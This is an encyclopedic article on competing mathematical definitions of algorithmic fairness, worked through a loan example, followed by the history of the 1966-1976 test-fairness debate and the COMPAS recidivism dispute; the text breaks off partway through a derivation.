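# Competing Definitions of Fairness in AI and the Case for Diverse Perspectives in Choosing Them

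## What a fairness definition measures

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated predictions and decisions treat people justly. Banks use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, courts use them to estimate which defendants will reoffend, and employers use them to sort job applications. Such a model can be accurate on average and still make most of its mistakes about one protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, for which unequal treatment raises legal or moral concerns. A fairness definition provides a way to measure whether this happens and a standard for judging whether the result is unfair.

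Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness definitions. Specialists in educational and employment testing wrote some down as early as the 1970s, and computer scientists produced most of the current ones in the 2010s. Proofs published in 2016 and 2017 showed that when groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, several of the best-known definitions cannot all hold at once except in special cases. A lender, court or regulator therefore has to choose among them on moral grounds, and much of the debate since has been about who should choose.

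### Hits, errors and rates

Some AI systems predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a loan applicant would repay. A lending system marks each applicant positive (approve) or negative (refuse), and comparing that mark with whether the applicant would in fact repay gives four cases. An approved applicant who would repay is a true positive, and one who would default is a false positive. A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative, and one who would have defaulted is a true negative.

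Suppose a lender has 100 loan applicants from each of two groups, A and B. In A, 60 would repay, and in B, 30 would, so the base rates of repayment are 60% and 30%. The lender sees only the applicants' records, so it will make mistakes whatever rule it follows. Rule 1 approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters in both groups. Rule 2 makes the same decisions as Rule 1 in A but is stricter in B, where it approves 28 people, 24 of whom repay.

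| | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both rules | 48 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| Group B, Rule 1 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 56 |
| Group B, Rule 2 | 24 | 4 | 6 | 66 |

These counts give different rates depending on the denominator. The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender approves, which is 48 out of 60 in group A. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves, which is 8 out of 40 in the same group. The positive predictive value is the share of approved people who repay, which is 48 out of 56 in group A.

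| | Group A, both rules | Group B, Rule 1 | Group B, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 56% | 38% | 28% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 5.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 85.7% | 63.2% | 85.7% |

A real lender could not fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In other fields, the recorded outcome is unreliable. Police data, for instance, show who was arrested, not who broke the law. These gaps and errors affect every fairness definition that uses the true outcome.

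A "positive" is a prediction that the outcome in question will occur, and whether it is welcome depends on the use. In lending, a positive brings a loan. A false negative denies a loan to someone who would have repaid it, while a false positive mainly costs the lender money. In crime prediction, a positive flags someone as high-risk, so a false positive may lead to higher bail or a longer time in jail for a person who would not have offended again. Equal true positive rates therefore protect loan applicants who would repay, but the corresponding protection for defendants who would not reoffend is equal false positive rates.

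The same kind of risk score can be a burden in one setting and a benefit in another. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the example of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which US federal courts use to direct efforts to reduce risk. A high-risk classification there may lead to something closer to help than to punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* argues that a surplus of false positives among Black inmates seems unfair to them if the flag leads to incarceration, but not if it leads to beneficial services.

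### Definitions that compare groups

G is the applicant's group, Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and Ŷ is 1 if the lender approves. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the lender approves an applicant from group A.

Demographic parity, which many authors call statistical parity, requires the lender to approve each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

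Neither rule satisfies statistical parity. The moral idea behind it is that goods such as credit or jobs should go to each group in proportion to its size, even if history has left the groups with different qualifications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links it to the four-fifths rule in the United States, which treats a selection rate below 80% of another group's as a warning sign. B's approval rate is 68% of A's under Rule 1 and 50% under Rule 2, so both fall below that threshold. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a milder variant, conditional statistical parity, which requires equal rates only among people who share attributes considered legitimate grounds for the decision.

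*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) raised two objections to demographic parity, and the loan example illustrates both. A lender could satisfy demographic parity by matching A's 56 approvals with 56 of the 70 people in B who would default and none of those who would repay. The definition also rules out perfect prediction, since a lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60 in A and 30 in B.

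*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes firms that are audited on whether they interview enough minority candidates, and that take less care to invite the strongest ones. A firm acting in bad faith could go further and choose weak minority candidates on purpose, then cite their failure as a reason to stop looking for others.

Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare only people with the same true outcome. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group:

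P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

The moral idea here is that people who would repay a loan deserve the same chance of getting one. Both rules meet this condition, giving loans to 80% of repayers in each group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for defaulters (Y = 0), so that false positive rates match too. Rule 1 meets this requirement, but Rule 2 gives defaulters a 20% chance of a loan in group A and a 5.7% chance in group B. The idea behind equalized odds is that people who would behave the same way should face the same risk of a mistake. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain this in terms of what people deserve: harmless people in one group have done nothing to warrant higher risk scores than harmless people in another. This argument is clearly strong for defendants, but weaker for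 defaulters in group B, whose complaint under Rule 2 would be that they lost a chance at a loan they were not going to repay.

Both definitions allow perfect prediction, and both change who is harmed when the decision-maker lacks information. Suppose a lender has little data on group B and cannot tell which members will repay. If it simply maximizes profit, it may refuse most of the group, including people who would have repaid. If it has to approve B's repayers as often as A's, it will also approve more defaulters by mistake, and it will lose money until it collects better information. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker.

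"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" compared how much profit a hypothetical lender could earn under each definition, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and treating race as the protected trait. The lender made money only on people with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default, and the paper calculated its most profitable cutoffs under each definition. A single cutoff for everybody earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones. Equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Under demographic parity, white and Asian applicants who would not have defaulted were less likely to qualify than black ones. Equalized odds earned less than equal opportunity because the lender could not use its more accurate predictions about white applicants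 and had to judge everybody as inaccurately as the group it predicted worst. The exact percentages depend partly on the definition of default, which was falling 90 days behind on any account. Of people at the usual cutoff, 18% did so, while their chance of defaulting on an individual new loan was only about 2%. The paper used the broader outcome because it made the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see.

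Predictive parity reverses the direction of the comparison. It starts from the people the lender approved and requires the same share of them to repay in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Under this definition, an approval should be equally good evidence about a person whichever group they belong to. Rule 2 meets it, with 85.7% in both groups, but Rule 1 does not, with 85.7% in one group and 63.2% in the other.

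Calibration within groups extends this idea to scores. Many lenders first compute a score S, an estimated probability of repayment, and then approve everyone above a cutoff. Calibration requires that, for every value s of the score,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s

so that among people with a score of 30%, 30% repay in A and 30% repay in B. (Chouldechova's version asks only that the two groups match at each score, without requiring the score to equal the probability.) Its defenders hold that a score should mean the same thing for everybody. Kleinberg and colleagues add a practical reason: if a score of 70% stood for different prospects in different groups, whoever used it would have an incentive to take the person's group into account.

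Calibration and predictive parity are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other. If approval and refusal are treated as a score with two values, calibration requires repayment rates to match across groups among the refused as well as the approved. Under Rule 2, 12 of the 44 people refused in A would have repaid (27.3%), against 6 of the 72 refused in B (8.3%). Rule 2 therefore meets predictive parity but fails calibration, while Rule 1 fails both.

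For the opposite case, suppose a calibrated score takes the values 90%, 70% and 10%. In group A, 40 applicants have the top score, 30 the middle one and 30 the lowest; in group B, the counts are 10, 20 and 70. The base rates are 60% and 30%, as before. A lender that approves everyone with a score of 70% or more will see 57 of 70 people repay in A (81.4%) and 23 of 30 in B (76.7%). Each score implies the same chance of repayment in both groups, but approved applicants in A repay more often because a larger share of them have the top score.

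Which of these numbers matters most depends partly on a person's role in the decision. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) suggests that predictive parity matters more to the decision-maker, and the balance of error rates more to applicants. A lender knows whom it approved and wants to know how many will repay. An applicant knows something about her own intention to repay and wants to know her chance of approval. The principle of treating like cases alike does not settle which measure to use because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it can mean either that people with the same prospects should get the same score or that people with the same score should have the same prospects.

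An auditor usually picks one definition, computes the gap between groups on a set of test data and compares it with a fixed threshold. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that this ignores chance. Rates for small groups are noisy, and groups shrink quickly when an auditor divides people by race, sex and age together. B has only 30 repayers. If the lender had refused three more of them, the true positive rate would have dropped from 80% to 70%, and a rule that seemed to satisfy equal opportunity would seem to violate it. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that account for group size and treat the result as inconclusive when there is too little data.

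### Definitions that start from the individual

Group averages can hide differences within a group. The six repayers in B whom both rules refuse might all be women, and comparing A with B would not reveal it. Hardt and colleagues also proved a deeper limit on this whole family of definitions, including their own. They constructed two situations. In one, the most accurate score uses a fact such as a great-great-grandfather's profession, which helps predict repayment only because it correlates with group membership. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge the two situations differently, but the statistics linking outcome, group and score can be identical in both. Any definition that uses only those three quantities must therefore give the same result for both, and distinguishing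 them requires information from outside the table.

Dwork and colleagues had already proposed one kind of outside information, a measure of how alike two people are for the purpose of the decision. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

In this formula, d(x, y) is the distance between applicants x and y, from 0 if they are alike in every relevant respect to 1 if they have nothing relevant in common. M(x) is the set of probabilities of approval and refusal that x faces, and D is the difference between two such sets. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points. A sharp cutoff violates this condition because nearly identical applicants on either side of it have approval chances of 100% and 0%. The definition therefore works with decisions that involve some randomness. A lender could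 satisfy it by giving everyone the same chance of approval, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most useful rule that meets the condition.

The moral idea is consistency, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces to Aristotle. Every pair of people whose predictions differ by more than the distance d between them counts as a violation, which makes the check much finer than a comparison of group averages. Defining d is difficult because someone has to decide which attributes count and how much. In a hiring example from *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), part of d is the difference in two applicants' job experience, divided by the largest such difference in the data.

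Dwork and colleagues call the availability of the similarity measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they wanted it public and open to revision. People would still disagree about which applicants count as similar. If Rule 2 holds B to a higher cutoff, it will refuse some people in B whose records match those of approved applicants in A, which is unfair under a measure based on records alone. Someone who thinks B's records understate what its members could do would count a strong applicant from B as similar to a still stronger one from A. Dwork and colleagues note that this is one philosophy behind affirmative action and that the measure can incorporate it. They also proved that individual fairness guarantees demographic parity only when the two groups as a whole are close together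 under the chosen measure, and A and B are not close under a measure based on the likelihood of repayment.

Counterfactual fairness draws on causes instead. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. The moral idea is that nobody's prospects should depend on group membership, whether directly or through its effects on the rest of a life. In symbols, for a person with record x and group g,

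P(Ŷ(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = g)

where Ŷ(G←A) is the decision the person would have received as a member of A. Working this out requires a causal model, a set of equations stating what influences what. It also requires background factors, usually written U, which stand for whatever about the person does not result from group membership. The calculation has three steps. One infers the person's background factors from the actual record, changes the group in the model, and recomputes everything that follows from the group, including the decision.

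Suppose that, in the model, membership of B lowers a person's income by $10,000 a year, and the lender approves incomes above $35,000. A member of B who earns $30,000 would have earned $40,000 as a member of A and would have got the loan, so the cutoff is unfair to her. If the lender instead ranks people by income after removing the group effect, the condition holds. If group has no effect on income in the model, the original cutoff is fair, even though the applicants and the decisions are the same and only the assumption about causes has changed.

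Leaving the group label out of the data does not guarantee fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. If members of one race also prefer red cars, without driving any worse, a price based on colour alone overcharges them. Including race in a simple linear model lets the insurer separate the two reasons for buying a red car and remove the overcharge, so using the protected trait makes the price fairer.

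Kusner and colleagues' definition differs most from equalized odds when prediction is perfect. A lender that foresaw every default would satisfy equalized odds, and Hardt and colleagues count that as an advantage of their definition. Kusner and colleagues disagree. If prejudiced employers turn away qualified people from group B, and those people default because they have no job, then group membership is among the causes of default, and a lender that relies on even a perfect forecast penalizes them for the employers' prejudice. The dispute is over whether a lender may treat the gap between the 60% and 30% base rates as a fact about applicants or should treat it as part of the injustice.

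Kusner and colleagues tested their method by predicting first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They assumed that race and sex influenced every available grade and test score, so they could not use any recorded feature directly. One version of their model instead estimated a hidden quantity, "knowledge", from the scores. Another used the part of each score that race and sex did not explain. The typical prediction error rose modestly, from 0.873 with all the data to 0.929 for the first version and 0.918 for the second. Switching students' race inside the causal model changed the ordinary predictions, but switching their sex made little difference. Because this check relied on the causal model being correct, it could not show whether the model was correct.

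More data could not, in general, settle which causal model is correct. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even experimental ones, and that such causal assumptions are in general unfalsifiable. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) notes that the definition refers to the true causal model of the world, while the practitioner has only an approximation. The choice of model can determine whether a decision counts as fair. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a lender or employer adjusts for education in a society with castes. The adjustment may hide discrimination if caste shapes who gets an education, but may remove a distortion if it does not.

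Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to ask what would happen if a person's race or sex were different, because the question assumes that the rest of the person could stay the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann hold that being steered towards or away from mathematics may be part of what it is to be a man or a woman in a given society, in which case the trait can't be cleanly separated from its effects. Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" and "sex" are shorthand for many specific events, some of which experimenters do change, as when they put different names on the same job application.

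## 1966 to 1976: rival definitions of a fair test

Several of these definitions first appeared in a dispute over school and job tests. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 barred federally funded bodies, including universities, from discriminating by race, color or national origin. It also barred larger employers from discriminating on those grounds or by religion or sex. Critics soon asked whether the tests that colleges and employers used to choose applicants broke the law. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the decade of research that followed and matches its definitions with those that computer scientists wrote later.

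The courts gave psychologists little guidance on what made a test fair. In 1964 a state examiner in Illinois found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black job applicant, because its five-minute screening test made no allowance for inequality between cultural groups. The Illinois Supreme Court then found that Myart had passed the test, and declined to rule on whether it was fair.

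In 1966, Robert Guion, who studied employment testing, wrote that an employer discriminates unfairly when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of being hired. This is close to individual fairness, if we measure how alike two people are by their probabilities of success. Guion saw that the definition would be difficult to apply, because an employer can observe who succeeds after hiring but can only estimate anyone's probability of success beforehand.

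### Equal predictions

Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, avoided that difficulty by comparing predictions with results. A college can plot its past students on a graph, test score against grade average, and fit the straight line that comes closest to the points. This regression line gives a predicted grade for every score:

predicted grade = a + b × score

where a and b are fixed numbers. In Cleary's definition, a test is biased for a group if the common line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for its members. Suppose the line predicts an average of 2.5 for a certain score, but Black students with that score earn 2.8. A college that relied on the line would underrate them, and Cleary thought errors in this direction were the ones that most suggested unfairness.

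Cleary compared scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), a college entrance test, with the grades of Black and white students at three integrated colleges. At the two eastern colleges, she found no significant difference between the groups' regression lines. At the third, in the Southwest, the regression line for both groups combined predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by her definition the SAT was slightly biased in their favor. Cleary warned that three colleges were too few to support a general conclusion. Most colleges kept no record of race, so judges classified students from identification photographs. At one college, Cleary checked their decisions against a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organization.

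In *Test Bias*, Temp (1971) examined the same question at 13 institutions. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. They add that the SAT may still be biased, only less so than the grades. For instance, if professors gave Black students unfairly low grades, a test could predict those grades accurately, or even overpredict them, and still understate what the students knew.

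Cleary worked for the Educational Testing Service. A test maker cannot always know who will take a test or how many places a college will have, so she treated bias as a property of the test. Her critics were more interested in how colleges used the scores.

### Equal chances for people who would succeed

Robert Thorndike replied in 1971 that the discussion so far had been oversimplified, because it assumed that grades or job ratings were a perfect measure of success. He and others also objected that one regression line can fit both groups and still produce very different error rates when their base rates differ. He proposed to set the cutoffs so that the number of people selected from each group is in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates should also stand at 50 to 80. In terms of true positives (TP), false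 positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), the ratio

(TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

must be the same in every group. In the earlier loan example, the lender approves 56 people in group A, where 60 would repay, a ratio of 0.93. Rule 2 approves 28 in group B, where 30 would repay, which is the same ratio. Rule 1 approves 38 there, a ratio of 1.27, and fails.

Thorndike's ratio depends only on how many people the lender approves, so, like demographic parity, it would let a lender approve people from B who would default in place of people who would repay. In 1973, Cole's *Bias in Selection* proposed a rule that prevents this substitution: people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in each group. Cole called it the equal opportunity model, and in 2016 Hardt and colleagues gave the same condition nearly the same name.

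Cole worked through an example in which 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 college places. One regression line fits both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition. But minority applicants score lower on average, and 31% of them would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants.

| Rule for filling the 100 places | Minority applicants admitted | Majority applicants admitted |
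|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted grades | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| In proportion to successes (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |

If the college admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades, a minority applicant who would succeed has about a 10% chance of a place, and a majority applicant who would succeed has about a 37% chance. Under Cole's rule, both have a 32% chance.

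The gap can widen when the test predicts less well for the minority. A high score is then weaker evidence that a person will succeed, so fewer people reach the required predicted grade. In another of Cole's examples, the college admits no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them would succeed. Under her rule, the college must admit more people from such a group, so the college bears the burden of poor prediction, as the lender does in Hardt and colleagues' later version.

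Cole's rule leads the college to admit more students who fail. In the two examples with the largest drops, the share of admitted students who succeed fell from 88% to 81% and from 81% to 75%. Cole found this acceptable, especially for public institutions, because she ranked their claim to successful students below the applicant's claim to an equal chance. Someone who ranks those claims the other way will prefer to admit the applicants with the highest predicted grades. So may a college that cares how well its students do, because Cole's rule, as she acknowledged, counts only whether a person succeeds.

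Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, defined what is now called predictive parity but did not recommend it. Flaugher (1973), in *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, explained four of the proposed definitions in nontechnical language and pointed out that a college could use a biased test fairly or an unbiased one unfairly. Under Cole's rule, the 4.5% admission rate in her example results from unfair use of an unbiased test.

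### Darlington's four correlations

Cleary defined fairness in terms of regression lines and Thorndike in terms of selection rates, which made their definitions hard to compare. In 1971 Richard Darlington restated both as correlations. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is 0 if they have no linear relation, 1 if they rise together in a perfect line, and −1 if one falls in a perfect line as the other rises. Here r(G, S) is the correlation between group and test score, r(G, Y) between group and outcome, and r(S, Y) between score and outcome.

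In this form, Cleary's criterion means that group adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome once the score is fixed. That holds when

r(G, Y) − r(G, S) × r(S, Y) = 0, so r(G, S) = r(G, Y) / r(S, Y)

Thorndike's criterion becomes r(G, S) = r(G, Y), so that the groups differ on the test as much as they differ in the outcome. Darlington added a criterion that exchanges the roles of score and outcome. Among people with the same outcome, group should have no further connection with the score:

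r(G, S) − r(G, Y) × r(S, Y) = 0, so r(G, S) = r(G, Y) × r(S, Y)

Equalized odds rests on the same idea. Finally, Darlington mentioned the simple requirement that r(G, S) = 0, which resembles demographic parity.

Suppose the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2. The table shows the correlation between group and score that each criterion would then allow for a weak test, a stronger test and a perfect test.

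| Criterion | r(S, Y) = 0.5 | r(S, Y) = 0.8 | r(S, Y) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's: r(G, Y) / r(S, Y) | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Thorndike's: r(G, Y) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Same outcome, same scores: r(G, Y) × r(S, Y) | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test with a correlation of 0.5 can therefore satisfy only one of them. Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if r(G, Y) / r(S, Y) = r(G, Y). Multiplying both sides by r(S, Y) gives r(G, Y) = r(G, Y) × r(S, Y), which is true only if the test is perfect (r(S, Y) = 1) or the groups do not differ in the outcome (r(G, Y) = 0). The same two exceptions apply when either criterion is compared with the criterion of equal scores for equal outcomes. If the groups do not differ, all four criteria require a correlation of 0 between group and score. If the test is perfect but the groups differ, the criterion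 of no link between group and score still conflicts with the other three.

Here, Cleary's criterion oddly allows a worse test to show larger differences between groups. If the correlation between score and outcome fell to 0.1, the criterion would require a correlation of 2 between group and score, which is impossible. The criterion of equal scores for equal outcomes instead requires a worse test to show smaller group differences. Thorndike's criterion lies between the two, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the restatement of Cleary's criterion, and the link between equal scores and equal outcomes, hold only if the three quantities follow a joint normal distribution, a condition Darlington did not mention.

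Darlington rejected all four. He wanted institutions to decide openly how much predicted performance they would give up to admit a member of a particular group, and to add that amount as a bonus to the person's predicted result. In Cole's example with 100 places, the college admits 20% of each group if the bonus is half a point on the outcome scale, and goes back to selecting by predicted grades if the bonus is zero.

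### The 1976 review

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined what happens when a definition covers the people a college rejects as well as those it selects. In the loan example, Rule 2 meets Thorndike's definition for approvals, but it refuses 44 people in A, where 40 would default, and 72 in B, where 70 would. The ratios of refusals to defaults are 1.10 and 1.03, so by the same definition its refusals are unfair. Unless the base rates are equal, both versions can hold only if the number selected in each group equals the number who would succeed. That is impossible in Cole's example, where about 231 applicants would succeed and the college has 100 places.

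Petersen and Novick also considered what is now called equalized odds but dismissed it because they thought it required equal base rates. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that this reasoning is flawed. Rule 1 is a counterexample because it meets equalized odds with unequal base rates.

Petersen and Novick concluded that the group definitions could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They preferred a method that requires the decision-maker to put a value on each possible result, such as admitting a student who succeeds or rejecting one who would have succeeded, and then choose the policy with the highest expected total value. The decision-maker could give great weight to equalizing opportunity and reducing disadvantage.

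### Objections from outside the testing profession

While these researchers debated how to use test scores, others wanted the testing to stop. Black psychologists founded the Association of Black Psychologists in 1968 after breaking with the American Psychological Association (APA), which they accused of neglecting racism and poverty. According to APA's chronology, the new group called for a moratorium on tests, which it considered culturally biased, racist and unfair. In the founding petition on the association's *About ABPsi* page, they also complained of the small number of Black psychologists and students and their poor representation within APA. An APA committee acknowledged problems with testing but replied that the main one was the misuse and misinterpretation of tests, not the tests themselves.

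In 1974, the NAACP passed a narrower resolution, calling for a moratorium on standardized tests that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Supporters of testing answered that alternatives such as interviews would let in more subjective bias.

Evidence that a test predicted grades equally well for both groups could not settle this argument. The Association of Black Psychologists objected that institutions used tests to justify denying people economic opportunities, and an accurate test can serve that purpose if earlier discrimination has affected both scores and grades. According to Education Week (1982), a National Academy of Sciences panel acknowledged that scores may reflect social inequities and discrimination, but held that new tests would not correct them and that nobody should expect a test to guarantee equal scores across groups. Another study described in the same article argued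 that colleges had never asked whether all applicants had had an equal opportunity to achieve, and recommended that colleges judge applicants' potential for learning instead of ranking them by test scores.

### Why the work stopped

Research on formal definitions of test fairness stopped almost immediately after the 1976 issue, according to Hutchinson and Mitchell. They quote a 2001 retrospective in which Cole and Michael Zieky judged that some 30 years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair, and no clear procedure for avoiding unfairness. The profession's views of fairness and the public's were also "often at odds".

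The disagreement is hard to blame on a lack of mathematics. By 1976 the field had formal versions of equal opportunity, predictive parity and equalized odds, and Darlington had shown that major criteria conflict, decades before computer scientists proved similar results in 2016 and 2017. Correcting Petersen and Novick's mistake would have left one more definition to consider, but no reason to choose it. Several participants attributed the problem to values at the time. Thorndike wrote in 1974 that a person's value system is deeply involved in any judgment of fair use, and Linn called in 1976 for researchers to deal with values explicitly. That same year John Hunter and Frank Schmidt traced the competing definitions to different ethical positions, such as individualism and proportional representation.

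Darlington's bonus and Petersen and Novick's utilities let institutions express their values as numbers, but did not establish who should set those numbers. A rejected applicant would probably set them differently from a college president. Researchers also could not tell from scores and grades alone why groups differed, and neither values nor better formulas could answer that question. Anne Anastasi had written in 1961 that a test score cannot reveal the origin of the behavior it reflects. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that researchers lost touch with the practical needs of politics and law as they pursued an unambiguous test of fairness.

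Meanwhile, courts and legislators made some of the choices. In 1975 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* that employers must show that such tests are reasonable measures of job performance. In 1981 the US Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank job seekers within their own racial or ethnic group. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993) describes how the agency scored Black, Hispanic and all other applicants separately and referred the highest scorers from each group to employers. The Justice Department called the practice intentional racial discrimination, and Congress outlawed race-based score adjustments in 1991. Employers who used the test without the adjustments still had no clear guidance on whether it would count as valid for a broad range of jobs.

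### What survived

Test makers continued to look for bias in single questions. Janice Scheuneman proposed in 1979 that a question is unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whichever group they belong to:

P(correct | ability, G = A) = P(correct | ability, G = B)

Test makers usually use the total test score to measure ability. If Black and white students with the same total differ sharply on one question, the test maker looks for the reason and may drop the question. This method, differential item functioning, became a standard tool. It is easier to apply than a definition of fair selection because the test maker already has all the data, and nobody has to decide who deserves a place.

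The method can miss a bias that runs through the whole test. If every question puts a group at the same disadvantage, the group's total scores fall too, and no single question stands out. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights therefore considered the method acceptable only for tests that had first passed a check like Cleary's. Most testing experts still preferred that kind of check in 1993. The other definitions remained in professional handbooks. In 2016, Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* still included the group definitions and their counterparts for rejected applicants.

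## 2016 to 2017: the COMPAS dispute and the proofs of conflict

In May 2016 the American news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts which defendants will commit new crimes, was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that sold it, rejected the charge. Both sides could support their claims with figures because they used different definitions of fairness. Over the following year, several teams of researchers proved that the two definitions usually conflict. Darlington had shown a similar conflict for test scores in 1971, but the COMPAS dispute concerned which defendants would wait for trial in jail.

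### Two ways to count the same errors

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It scores each defendant from 1 to 10 using 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from records. Race is not one of the inputs. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. It told ProPublica that the formula includes factors such as education and employment, but kept the exact calculation secret. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer the questionnaire, and the county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

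ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the investigation. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in the county in 2013 and 2014, kept those of people awaiting trial, and matched them by name and date of birth with criminal records up to April 2016. They counted a defendant as a reoffender if police arrested that person for a new crime within two years, ignoring traffic tickets and missed court dates. A medium or high score counted as a prediction of reoffending. These are the results for the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants with enough follow-up:

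| | Low score, no new arrest | Medium or high score, no new arrest | Low score, new arrest | Medium or high score, new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 |
| White defendants | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again, then compared the scores of Black and white defendants within each group. The false positive rate, the share of defendants with no new arrest who had received a medium or high score, was 44.8% for Black defendants and 23.5% for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of rearrested defendants who had received a low score, was higher for white defendants, at 47.7% compared with 28.0% for Black defendants.

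In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe (now equivant) "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias and defends COMPAS by citing predictive parity. Among people with a medium or high score, 63.0% of Black defendants and 59.1% of white defendants had a new arrest, so such a score gave a judge about the same reason for concern in either case. The scores were also roughly calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) found that among defendants with a score of 7, 61% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants were rearrested.

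Both sets of numbers come from the same table, which shows false alarms for 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants. ProPublica divided each count by the number of defendants of that race with no new arrest, which gives 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe divided each count by the number of defendants of that race with a medium or high score, which gives 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the view that a score might be unbiased from a sentencer's perspective and still biased from a defendant's.

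The gap in false positive rates remained under a stricter cutoff. ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, and some critics thought this cutoff was too low. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge.

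Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had applied its two-year limit incorrectly. ProPublica dropped people it had followed for less than two years if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they did. The data therefore include too many reoffenders, which raises the base rates and the positive predictive values. The false positive and false negative rates should change little, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The mistake matters more for studies that use the uncorrected base rates of 51% and 39%.

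### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' measures are tied together by the base rate. In a group of n people with base rate p, there are pn people for whom the outcome is true. Multiplying by the true positive rate (TPR) gives the number of true positives:

TP = TPR × pn

If the positive predictive value is PPV, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives for every true one:

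FP = TPR × pn × (1 − PPV) / PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)n people for whom the outcome is false gives the false positive rate (FPR):

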